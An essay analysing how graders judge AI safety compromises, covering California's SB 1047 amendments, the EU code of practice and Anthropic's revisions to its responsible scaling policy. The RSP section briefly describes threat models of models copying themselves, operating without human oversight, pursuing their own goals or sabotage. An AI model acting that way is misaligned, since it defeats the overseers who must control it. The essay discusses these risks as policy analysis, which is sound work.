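# Ratchet or safety-washing: how assumed stakes decide the grade of compromises on AI safety

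## What it means to grade a compromise on AI safety

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. In August, shortly before the final votes, he accepted amendments that removed the regulator the bill would have created and most of the state's power to act against a developer before harm occurred. Wiener treated the changes as necessary to pass the bill. In a statement reported by Pluribus News, he called them "very reasonable" and said he had addressed the core concerns of the AI company Anthropic and many others in the industry. Eleveld and Jaisimha, the two founders of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that works on AI safeguards, thought the same amendments defeated the bill's purpose. They wrote in *California SB 1047* (2024) that industry lobbying had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog".

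Part of this disagreement is about facts. Eleveld and Jaisimha wrote that the state attorney general could now sue only after a model had caused harm, which they compared to holding an oil driller accountable only after a spill. Calvin, who was policy counsel at a group backing the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that civil penalties also remained available where a violation created an imminent risk, and that a court could still order a developer to stop, though the bar for such an order was high. Correcting this point does not reconcile the two verdicts. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which defended the bill against its opponents, described the change correctly and still concluded that it "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill.

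A grader, meaning anyone who judges whether a compromise was worth having, therefore needs more than an accurate reading of the text. The same is true of two other compromises that people have graded in equally opposite ways: the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves.

### The three compromises

In its final form, SB 1047 covered developers who used more than $100 million of computing power to train a model. It required them to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, write and follow a safety protocol, and undergo yearly outside audits. The state Senate passed it 29 to 9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

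The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote it over several drafts, with comments from companies and civil society. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that most developers of the most capable models signed it, but Meta did not. Signatories must write safety policies and descriptions of their models, but they don't have to publish them in full.

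A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company's statement of which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and which safeguards it will adopt if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Other companies followed with similar documents under other names, and the general term is "safety framework". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they usually include both conditions for halting development and an intention to revise the policy from time to time. Revisions are frequent; Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026.

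### Ratchet and safety-washing

A ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn in only one direction. Climate negotiators borrowed the word for the Paris Agreement, under which each country's new pledge should go beyond its previous one. In AI policy, a ratchet is a measure that lawmakers or companies can tighten later but can't easily loosen, so that a weak rule leads to a strong one.

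Supporters of the compromises mostly describe the ratchet in other words. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that he hoped regulators would take company practice as a "floor" if political will turned out to be strong. He helped devise the first RSPs and now works at Anthropic, so he is grading his own work and his employer's. Despite their criticism, Eleveld and Jaisimha hoped that SB 1047 would become a foundation for California to build on. They feared that lawmakers would instead ignore the problem in later sessions, believing the bill had dealt with it. Some opponents of regulation object to it because they also expect a ratchet. According to Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, AI companies resisted SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, as the first step down a slippery slope.

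To act as a ratchet, a measure must be hard to loosen as well as easy to tighten. A company can strengthen or weaken its own safety framework whenever it likes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the strains in current AI governance, notes that companies revise their commitments unilaterally and that when one lowers its standards, the market gives the others a reason to follow. A company policy becomes part of a ratchet only if something outside the company holds it in place, most obviously a law that requires the practice. There is some sign that company policies can influence legislation in this way. One commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* thought that Anthropic's policy had probably helped to make such policies prominent, and pointed to the safety protocols in SB 1047. This is an informed impression, and it does not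 separate the policy's influence from that of the general rise in concern about AI over the same months.

The word "safety-washing" has a clearer origin. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed it by analogy with greenwashing, the practice of presenting a company or product as kinder to the environment than it is. Adam Scholl expected that, as AI safety attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to present their projects as safer than they were. He may not have been the first to use the term, since one reader recalled hearing it often among people working on AI ethics in 2018. A few months later *Beware safety-washing* offered a definition: misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when this is not so. (Machine learning researchers have since given the phrase a separate technical use. *Safety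 Washing*, a 2026 paper, applies it to tests that overestimate how safe a language model is.)

Calling a measure safety-washing can mean that somebody intends to mislead, or that the measure fails to change behaviour, whatever the intent. Scholl's example of a hotel sign asking guests to reuse their towels shows the difference. The sign may save a little water, and some of the people who put up such signs sincerely care. A reader of his post described failing despite sincere intentions. He had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and came to think that he had been choosing work that looked like a contribution to safety, with only a strained account of how it would lead to safer AI. A measure can also be presented misleadingly and still have real effects. The commenter who credited Anthropic's policy with influencing other companies also thought that Anthropic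 had presented it misleadingly, because it did not strictly require a pause and he did not expect Anthropic to stop and wait until it had sufficient safeguards.

An accusation of intent requires evidence of what the drafters believed when they wrote the text, while an accusation of failure requires evidence of what developers did afterwards and what they would have done anyway. Whether the measure failed matters more for judging a compromise. Safety-washing in this sense means presenting a measure as protection against AI risk when it changes little of what developers do. Wiener's amended bill could fit that description even if he was entirely sincere.

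A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* objected to the term itself. They argued that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so people could use the term as a "bludgeon" against those who favour a different approach. The objection is strong when a grader claims to know that some line of research or some safeguard does not reduce risk. It has less force against claims about a company's conduct, because outsiders can sometimes find out whether the company ran a test, delayed a release or hired a security team. Even then, a grader who says a compromise "changes little" has to specify what they are comparing it with.

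### Three baselines

The baseline is what a grader compares the compromise with. Graders of AI policy use three baselines: no measure at all, the best alternative on offer, and whatever would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They often don't say which one they are using.

The grade SB 53 gets depends on what it is compared with. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers, and it makes their own commitments legally binding. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls the law "a first step" towards transparency, so it passes when compared with no measure. But ARI also argues that the law falls short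 as a national rule, because it provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the attorney general. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough". ARI was asking whether the law would be adequate for the whole country, which is a lower bar than preventing a catastrophe, so a law that fails ARI's test also fails the stricter one. A grader can consistently judge SB 53 to be both better than nothing and inadequate.

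The best alternative on offer is the hardest baseline to apply, because it rests on a political forecast. Eleveld and Jaisimha measured the amended SB 1047 against the bill of February 2024. That comparison is fair only if the February bill could have become law. Wiener's defence assumes that it could not, and he had some grounds. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic had signalled in July that it could support the bill if the legislature shifted it away from enforcement before harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, judged in his detailed *Guide to SB 1047* that the amended version was by far the best light-touch bill anyone was going to get. Newsom's veto complicates both positions. If he would not sign the weaker bill, he would hardly have signed the stronger one, so the February text was probably never on offer. But the concessions did not win his signature either. Where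 no stronger measure could have passed, the second baseline is the same as the first, and the only question left is whether the compromise is better than nothing.

The same difficulty arises with company policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped what many readers had taken as a promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. Karnofsky defended the change partly by arguing that companies were not planning to pause unilaterally, regardless of their written policies. GovAI, a research institute, similarly judged that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments a company will not follow. Both compare the new policy with a promise that Anthropic would have broken, while critics who assume Anthropic would have kept the promise see a much larger loss.

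### The two assumptions

Graders also make two assumptions about the world rather than the measure. Required risk reduction is how far the risk of catastrophe must fall before a grader calls a measure adequate. Time remaining is how many years the grader expects to pass before AI systems become so dangerous that new rules would come too late.

A simple model shows how these two can settle a verdict. Let *r* be the reduction in risk that a measure brings at once, *g* the further reduction from each later round of tightening, and *n* the number of rounds that fit into the time remaining. With *R* as the required reduction, the grader calls the measure adequate if

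*r* + *g* × *n* ≥ *R*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law takes one percentage point off the risk of catastrophe at once, and that each later round takes three years and removes another four points. Three graders who agree on all of this can still differ:

| | Required reduction | Years remaining | Rounds that fit | Total reduction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grader | 10 points | 4 | 1 | 5 points | Inadequate |
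| Second grader | 10 points | 12 | 4 | 17 points | Adequate |
| Third grader | 1 point | 4 | 1 | 5 points | Adequate |

If a careful study found the law three times as effective at the start as everyone had thought, no verdict would change. To satisfy the first grader, the law would have to achieve six times as much at once. The third grader was content with the original single point and would be content even if no later round ever came. These two graders' assumptions settle their verdicts before they read the law. Only the second grader's verdict depends on whether the tightening happens. Without it, the total stays at one point, or three after the study, and the verdict flips.

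The model also makes partial measures look better, because it assumes that reductions in risk add up. Some graders think measures change the outcome very little below a high level of effort, so they would give the early rounds almost no credit. Karnofsky describes this view and rejects it. He aims to lower risk on the margin, with the most reduction for each unit of "business pain". By that standard, a measure that helps slightly and causes little business pain can hardly fail for being too small.

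Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would by default kill everyone, is at the other end. After Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, he wrote that he had never had even the "tiniest credence" in it, as quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A commenter asked where he had called the policy empty in advance. The request was reasonable, since a forecast deserves credit only if somebody can check it. But a verdict reached before the evidence may still be right, and Anthropic did abandon the commitment that mattered most to its critics. Karnofsky says the policy did lead Anthropic to make some of its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons than they would otherwise have been. A grader who requires a very large reduction in risk can fully accept that claim without changing the verdict.

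The designers of these policies hoped to get around such differences. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Karnofsky argues that companies can adopt commitments of the form "if a model can do this, these safeguards must be in place" without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent. That is plausible, since two people with different expectations can sign the same conditional promise, but they would still grade it differently. Someone who expects dangerous systems in three years needs the safeguards to exist by then, while someone who expects them in twenty can wait for several revisions. How soon voluntary commitments need to be followed by stronger measures also depends on the time remaining. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford called voluntary commitments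 a better place to start than readers might think, but said stronger measures would soon be necessary.

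## What the California bill and the EU code gave up and kept

The bill that AI companies attacked in July 2024 had changed by the time Newsom vetoed it in September. A comparison of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) as it stood on 3 July with the version the Legislature passed at the end of August shows that most of the changes weakened the bill. A few strengthened it, and some of those received little attention at the time.

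Wiener had signalled part of this in June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) recorded his commitment to keep working on the enforcement provisions, the whistleblower protections and the structure of the oversight board. The committee already considered the bill's requirements "not onerous". The main round of amendments came on 15 August, when the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

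### The August amendments to SB 1047

**From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".** Both the July text and the final text required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a large model. In the July text, the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of a critical harm. The final text required the developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Critical harms covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight.

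Calvin explains that reasonable care, the most common standard in existing liability law, means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The new wording shifted the test from what the evidence showed about the model to how the developer behaved. A developer who tested carefully and got inconclusive results could more easily claim to have met the new standard than the old one.

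The gap was narrower than the two phrases suggest. The July text stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, and both versions barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The prohibition changed slightly, from covering a risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm in July to a risk that it "will cause or materially enable" one in August.

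The final text also listed factors for a court to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. One was how its protocol compared in quality with those of developers with similarly powerful models. This would have put pressure on a company that lagged behind its competitors, but much less on an industry in which every company did little. The bill made the factors relevant "but not conclusive", so a court could still have found the whole industry careless.

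The July bill would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The Division would have reviewed developers' yearly compliance reports, advised the attorney general on possible violations, issued safety standards and published anonymised reports of safety incidents. The August amendments removed the Division, which Calvin says was a response to stakeholders' worries about institutional overhead.

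The existing Government Operations Agency took over three of the Division's tasks: updating the computing threshold that determined which models the bill covered, issuing safety guidance, and regulating auditors. The amendments kept the Board and expanded it to nine members, including experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. They also made the rules for auditors binding, whereas the Division could only have issued guidance. The main loss was an office whose staff would have read the compliance reports as their regular work. The final version sent the reports to the attorney general, whose office has many other duties.

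**The perjury penalty.** The July version of the bill required a senior officer of the company to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The final text replaced the certification with a "statement of compliance", signed by an officer of the same rank. Calvin notes that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still have applied. Of the five main concessions, this one probably changed the bill least.

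The July text let the attorney general seek a civil penalty for any violation from 2026 onwards, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final text kept these percentages but limited the penalty to violations that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

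The provision on court orders changed in the opposite direction. Under the July text, a court could have ordered a developer to change, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The August text removed that condition, along with the explicit references to shutdown and deletion. It instead allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction, which under general California law requires a threat of irreparable injury.

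The August version of the bill weakened deterrence, most clearly for a developer who never writes a protocol but whose model has not yet endangered anyone. Under the July version, this developer would have faced a fine. Under the August version, the attorney general could at most have asked a judge to order compliance, with no fine for the months of delay.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually for a narrower purpose and at much lower cost. The July text treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations as a developer with full obligations. The final text applied these obligations only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. Calvin describes this as protection for the open-source community, whose members build on models others release, and adds that no agency could have changed the dollar figure.

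At first the new floor would have exempted few people, if any. The bill's two thresholds for a new model meet if 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million. At that price, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost $30 million, well above the floor. The floor would have begun to matter once the price of computing fell by about two-thirds, or if the agency had lowered the number of operations.

### What stayed, and what grew stronger

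Developers still had to be able to promptly shut down any covered model they controlled, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing clusters still had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Employees could still report a dangerous model to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, even if their employer had broken no law. The amendments let contractors use the developer's internal reporting process instead of setting up their own.

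The final text strengthened two protections. In the July text, developers had to send their safety protocols to the Frontier Model Division. The final text removed the Division and required developers to publish the protocols and give the attorney general the full version on request. Developers could redact the published version only to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that was confidential by law. The final text also moved the start of yearly outside audits from 2028 to 2026 and required developers to publish the auditors' reports, with the same exceptions.

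Under the final bill, an auditor who knowingly misrepresented the facts could be fined even if no harm had occurred. In this respect, the bill was stricter with auditors than with the developers they audited.

Calvin also describes a change in the timing of tests. The July text required developers to specify their tests before training, in enough detail for others to repeat them. The final text required a testing procedure before training and a record of the specific tests before release. Although this loosened what developers had to specify before training, it may also have improved the tests, because testing a new model often raises questions that nobody had thought of when training began, and a list fixed months earlier could have missed them.

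### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

In its letter of 23 July to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the California bill as it stood but promised support if the legislature accepted all its amendments. It wanted the bill to rely on deterrence instead of enforcement before harm occurred. Companies would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not prescribe its content. A company would share liability if shortcomings in its protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

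The argument rested on how little anyone knew about good practice. Anthropic wrote that its leaders had spent months drafting its own policy, yet the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. A state agency with no experience of building such models could easily require the wrong precautions and lock the industry into them. But deterrence works only on companies that believe a catastrophe is possible. Anthropic acknowledged this and presented it as an advantage, because sceptics could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril". Much of the peril would fall on the public, however, and a catastrophe with mass casualties could easily cost more than any company could pay.

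The legislature accepted many of Anthropic's requests. It dropped the Frontier Model Division, the perjury penalty, and a requirement that developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices. It also made the quality of a company's protocol relevant to whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic had asked for a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The legislature adopted only the $10 million figure, which is stricter for expensive models. For a model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's formula would have exempted any fine-tuning below $100 million.

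The legislature rejected other requests from Anthropic, which had wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, no identity checks on computing customers, and whistleblower protection only for reports of false statements or breaches of a company's own protocol.

On enforcement before harm, the final bill was weaker than Anthropic's proposal in one respect and stronger in another. Anthropic had proposed to keep such enforcement where a company failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, but the final bill allowed civil penalties for those failures only if they led to harm or imminent danger. The bill also kept the attorney general's power to seek a court order over any violation, which was more than Anthropic wanted.

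On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as about halfway between its own version and the original bill, and judged that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It saw the main benefit as requiring every large developer to adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it, since some companies had none and nothing prevented the others from making misleading claims. It still worried about the attorney general's power to seek injunctions and the new rules for auditors, which it thought could indirectly bring back prescriptive enforcement.

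In the letter, Anthropic also argued that a transparency rule alone would not be enough, because companies could declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It thought stronger incentives were also needed, and that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, when best practice was better established.

Anthropic should not get the credit or blame for every change. Wiener had already promised in June to revisit enforcement, and Calvin attributes the amendments to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Anthropic asked for most of the major concessions in a letter shortly before the legislature made them, but the legislature might have made them without that request.

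### The veto

Opposition continued after the amendments. On 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" in the bill's basic design, and three days later the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged Newsom to veto it. The amendments also did not visibly widen support in the legislature. The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1, and it approved the weaker version in August by 29 to 9. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16, according to Tech Policy Press. The bill may have needed the amendments to pass there, but there was no vote on the July text for comparison.

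In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, and he warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

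Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a state law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. The same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he announced that his administration had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state.

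Hardly any of Newsom's reasons for the veto had to do with what Wiener had conceded. He did not complain about perjury, and the Division he might have objected to was no longer in the bill. He mainly objected to the $100 million threshold, which spared small companies and which supporters had presented as a sign of the bill's moderation. If his stated reasons were his real ones, weaker enforcement could not have satisfied him. If he was responding mainly to industry pressure, the concessions were too small to relieve it. The legislature did not override the veto.

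### The legal standing of the EU code

In the European Union, by contrast, the law was already in force when drafting of the code began. The AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Companies with the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks" (risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole), report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047.

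These duties are broad, and the code of practice spells out how to fulfil them. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies, at least until formal European standards exist. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties but must show by other means that it meets them. Concessions in the code therefore affected how precisely the duties were defined but, unlike California's amendments, could not repeal them.

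The experts who drafted the code took comments from nearly a thousand participants. They published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act. The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk.

### What changed between the drafts

The drafters shortened the list of risks that every signatory must assess. The November draft named six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the use of AI to automate AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The December draft no longer treated automated AI research as a separate category, but kept discrimination. In March the drafters moved discrimination to a second list of risks that companies might consider, which left four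 on the mandatory list, and the final text has the same four.

This concession mattered little to someone concerned mainly with catastrophe, since all four remaining risks can lead to one, but it was the most important in the code for someone concerned with fundamental rights. The final text partly made up for it by requiring signatories to use a structured process to identify risks beyond the four named ones, and to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A company could still conclude that discrimination by its model was not a systemic risk, but it would have to examine the question first.

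The code's requirement for outside evaluation became firmer and then somewhat narrower. The November draft called for independent expert testing but left much of the timing and method open. The March draft required signatories to obtain an independent external assessment of systemic risk before releasing a model, unless the model was sufficiently safe. The final text requires external evaluation of the model itself, which is only one part of assessing the risk. It also lets a company go without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

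The first exception is reasonable if companies apply it honestly, because retesting near-identical models uses up scarce expertise. The second is more open to abuse, since the company itself conducts the search for evaluators. Even so, the EU code's evaluators would test the model, whereas SB 1047's auditors would have checked whether the developer had complied with the law. Such an audit could find that a company followed its protocol perfectly and still miss a dangerous capability that the protocol did not cover.

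The final EU code made incident reporting more precise than the Act, which requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. California's flat 72-hour deadline would have been stricter in most of these cases, but only the European regime took effect.

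The code's publication requirements shifted furthest in the companies' favour. The November draft expected signatories to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models, with sensitive passages removed. The final text requires them to publish only summaries, and only if and to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The full documents go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

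When California's legislature abolished the office that would have received the safety protocols, it gave them to the public instead. The EU kept its regulator but gave the public less information. Which approach protects better depends on who is more likely to notice a weak safety plan and act on it. A regulator can demand the missing details and impose a fine, while outside researchers and journalists can compare companies with each other and criticise the regulator.

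### Signatures and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it had to show by other means that it met the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

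The duties for new models applied from 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. It also promised to treat signatories who had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

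The Commission can impose a fine before any harm occurs. California's legislature gave up this power in August 2024. The EU's fines could be much larger, because they grow with a company's turnover rather than with the cost of training one model. Whether companies fear them will depend on how the Commission uses its power. By early October 2026 it had held that power for two months, which is hardly enough time to complete a contested case.

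### The concessions by function

A safety rule can prevent harm by requiring precautions, detect dangers through tests, audits and reports, make a company liable for what it did wrong, or give outsiders information. The table sorts the main concessions by which of these four functions they affected most. Letters and the sponsor's explanations show who wanted many of the changes to the California bill. The European drafters revised each version of the code after a broad consultation, so particular changes are harder to trace to one company.

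| Concession | Who sought it | Function |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: "reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" | Anthropic, which wanted reasonable care judged after a catastrophe | Prevention and liability |
| SB 1047: no Frontier Model Division | Anthropic, and others worried about overhead | Detection |
| SB 1047: no perjury penalty | Anthropic | Liability |
| SB 1047: no civil penalties for developers' safety violations before harm or imminent danger | Anthropic in part; it would have kept enforcement for missing protocols | Prevention and liability |
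| SB 1047: $10 million floor for fine-tuning | Anthropic, with open-source developers as the intended beneficiaries | Prevention |
| EU code: discrimination leaves the mandatory list | Drafters, after consultation | Prevention |
| EU code: exceptions to outside evaluation | Drafters, after consultation | Detection |
| EU code: public summaries only where necessary | Drafters, after consultation | Disclosure |

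## What company safety frameworks promised and how they changed

Companies have changed their safety frameworks while the frameworks were in force, whereas SB 1047 changed before it could become law and the EU code changed before anyone signed it. Anthropic's RSP is the clearest example, because the company keeps a public log of its revisions. According to GovAI, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks.

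### How an if-then commitment works

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy that consisted mainly of if-then commitments (Anthropic, 2023). If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would stop until it had the required safeguards. Anthropic called the levels AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. The main promises concerned ASL-3.

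A model crossed the ASL-3 threshold if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. It also crossed the threshold if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help, which Anthropic defined as an overall success rate of 50 percent on a list of tasks. Trained refusals did not count in a model's favour, because anyone who stole the model could almost certainly remove them for less than 1 percent of the original training cost.

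The company promised to test for these abilities every three months, and also whenever a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) had grown fourfold. The tests had to trigger at no more than a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that falls just short of triggering one test can grow at most fourfold before the next, so it should still be below the dangerous level. The calculation works only if the testers know roughly where that level is.

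A model that crossed the threshold needed two sets of safeguards. Before training it any further, Anthropic had to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that criminal and terrorist groups were unlikely to steal them and states could not do so without significant expense. Before releasing it, Anthropic had to run automatic filters for misuse. Leading experts also had to spend dozens of hours on each dangerous topic attacking the model's defences and fail to get significant help with a catastrophe.

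If a model triggered a test before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write a better test, update the policy and continue. Otherwise training would stay on hold until the measures were in place. If a model had already gone past the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

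For the most dangerous systems, Anthropic had promised to wait for safeguards that nobody had yet specified. It had not defined ASL-4 and promised to do so before it trained an ASL-3 model. The company compared this approach to "building the airplane while flying it".

### How the exceptions grew

Anthropic could change any part of the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The first version also contained an escape clause, a provision that lets a company relax its commitments because of what others do. It applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only where AI could help prevent the catastrophe. Anthropic would consult governments and explain its case publicly as far as possible.

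A footnote stated that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it was not acceptable for Anthropic's models to do so. The reason given was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

In the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But this version also contained a much broader escape clause, which GovAI quotes. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. A competitor that was about as capable and less careful was enough to trigger this clause, even without a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. A market with several leading companies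 is likely to include such a competitor.

The second version also relaxed the testing rules, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the sixfold buffer. The threshold for self-copying became a "checkpoint" that led to more testing instead of stronger safeguards. In other respects the policy became stricter. Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far from a threshold, and the policy added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

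Anthropic had failed to meet some of the rules it relaxed. In its log, Anthropic (2026) reports that it completed one round of tests three days late, that some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, and rushed tests may well be worse than late ones. The missing buffer was more serious, because the plan for stopping in time depended on it, and Anthropic concluded that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence.

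The company made two more changes shortly before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by ordinary users was the greater danger. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month.

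Despite these changes, the central mechanism worked at ASL-3. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution, and it found that it could do so at a reasonable cost to the business. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the company would have kept a very costly promise.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The company explained that it was difficult to prove a model was dangerous, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that one company could hardly achieve the higher-level safeguards alone (Anthropic, 2026).

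Any if-then commitment depends on showing whether its condition has been met, which can be difficult. Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

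A similar problem had arisen with AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to show how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

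Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that would double the pace of AI progress. The timing is awkward for Anthropic but doesn't prove a motive. The company did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

The largest change was that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Critics saw this as a broken promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, though he granted that the policy was easy to read as binding.

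The strongest security standard also stopped being binding. The research organisation RAND has defined a scale of security levels for AI models, on which level 4 would protect the weights against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic had previously committed to security of this kind for more capable models. Version 3.0 lists it among "industry-wide recommendations", which the company will promote but won't necessarily follow alone. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards already in place and committed to maintaining them whatever its competitors do.

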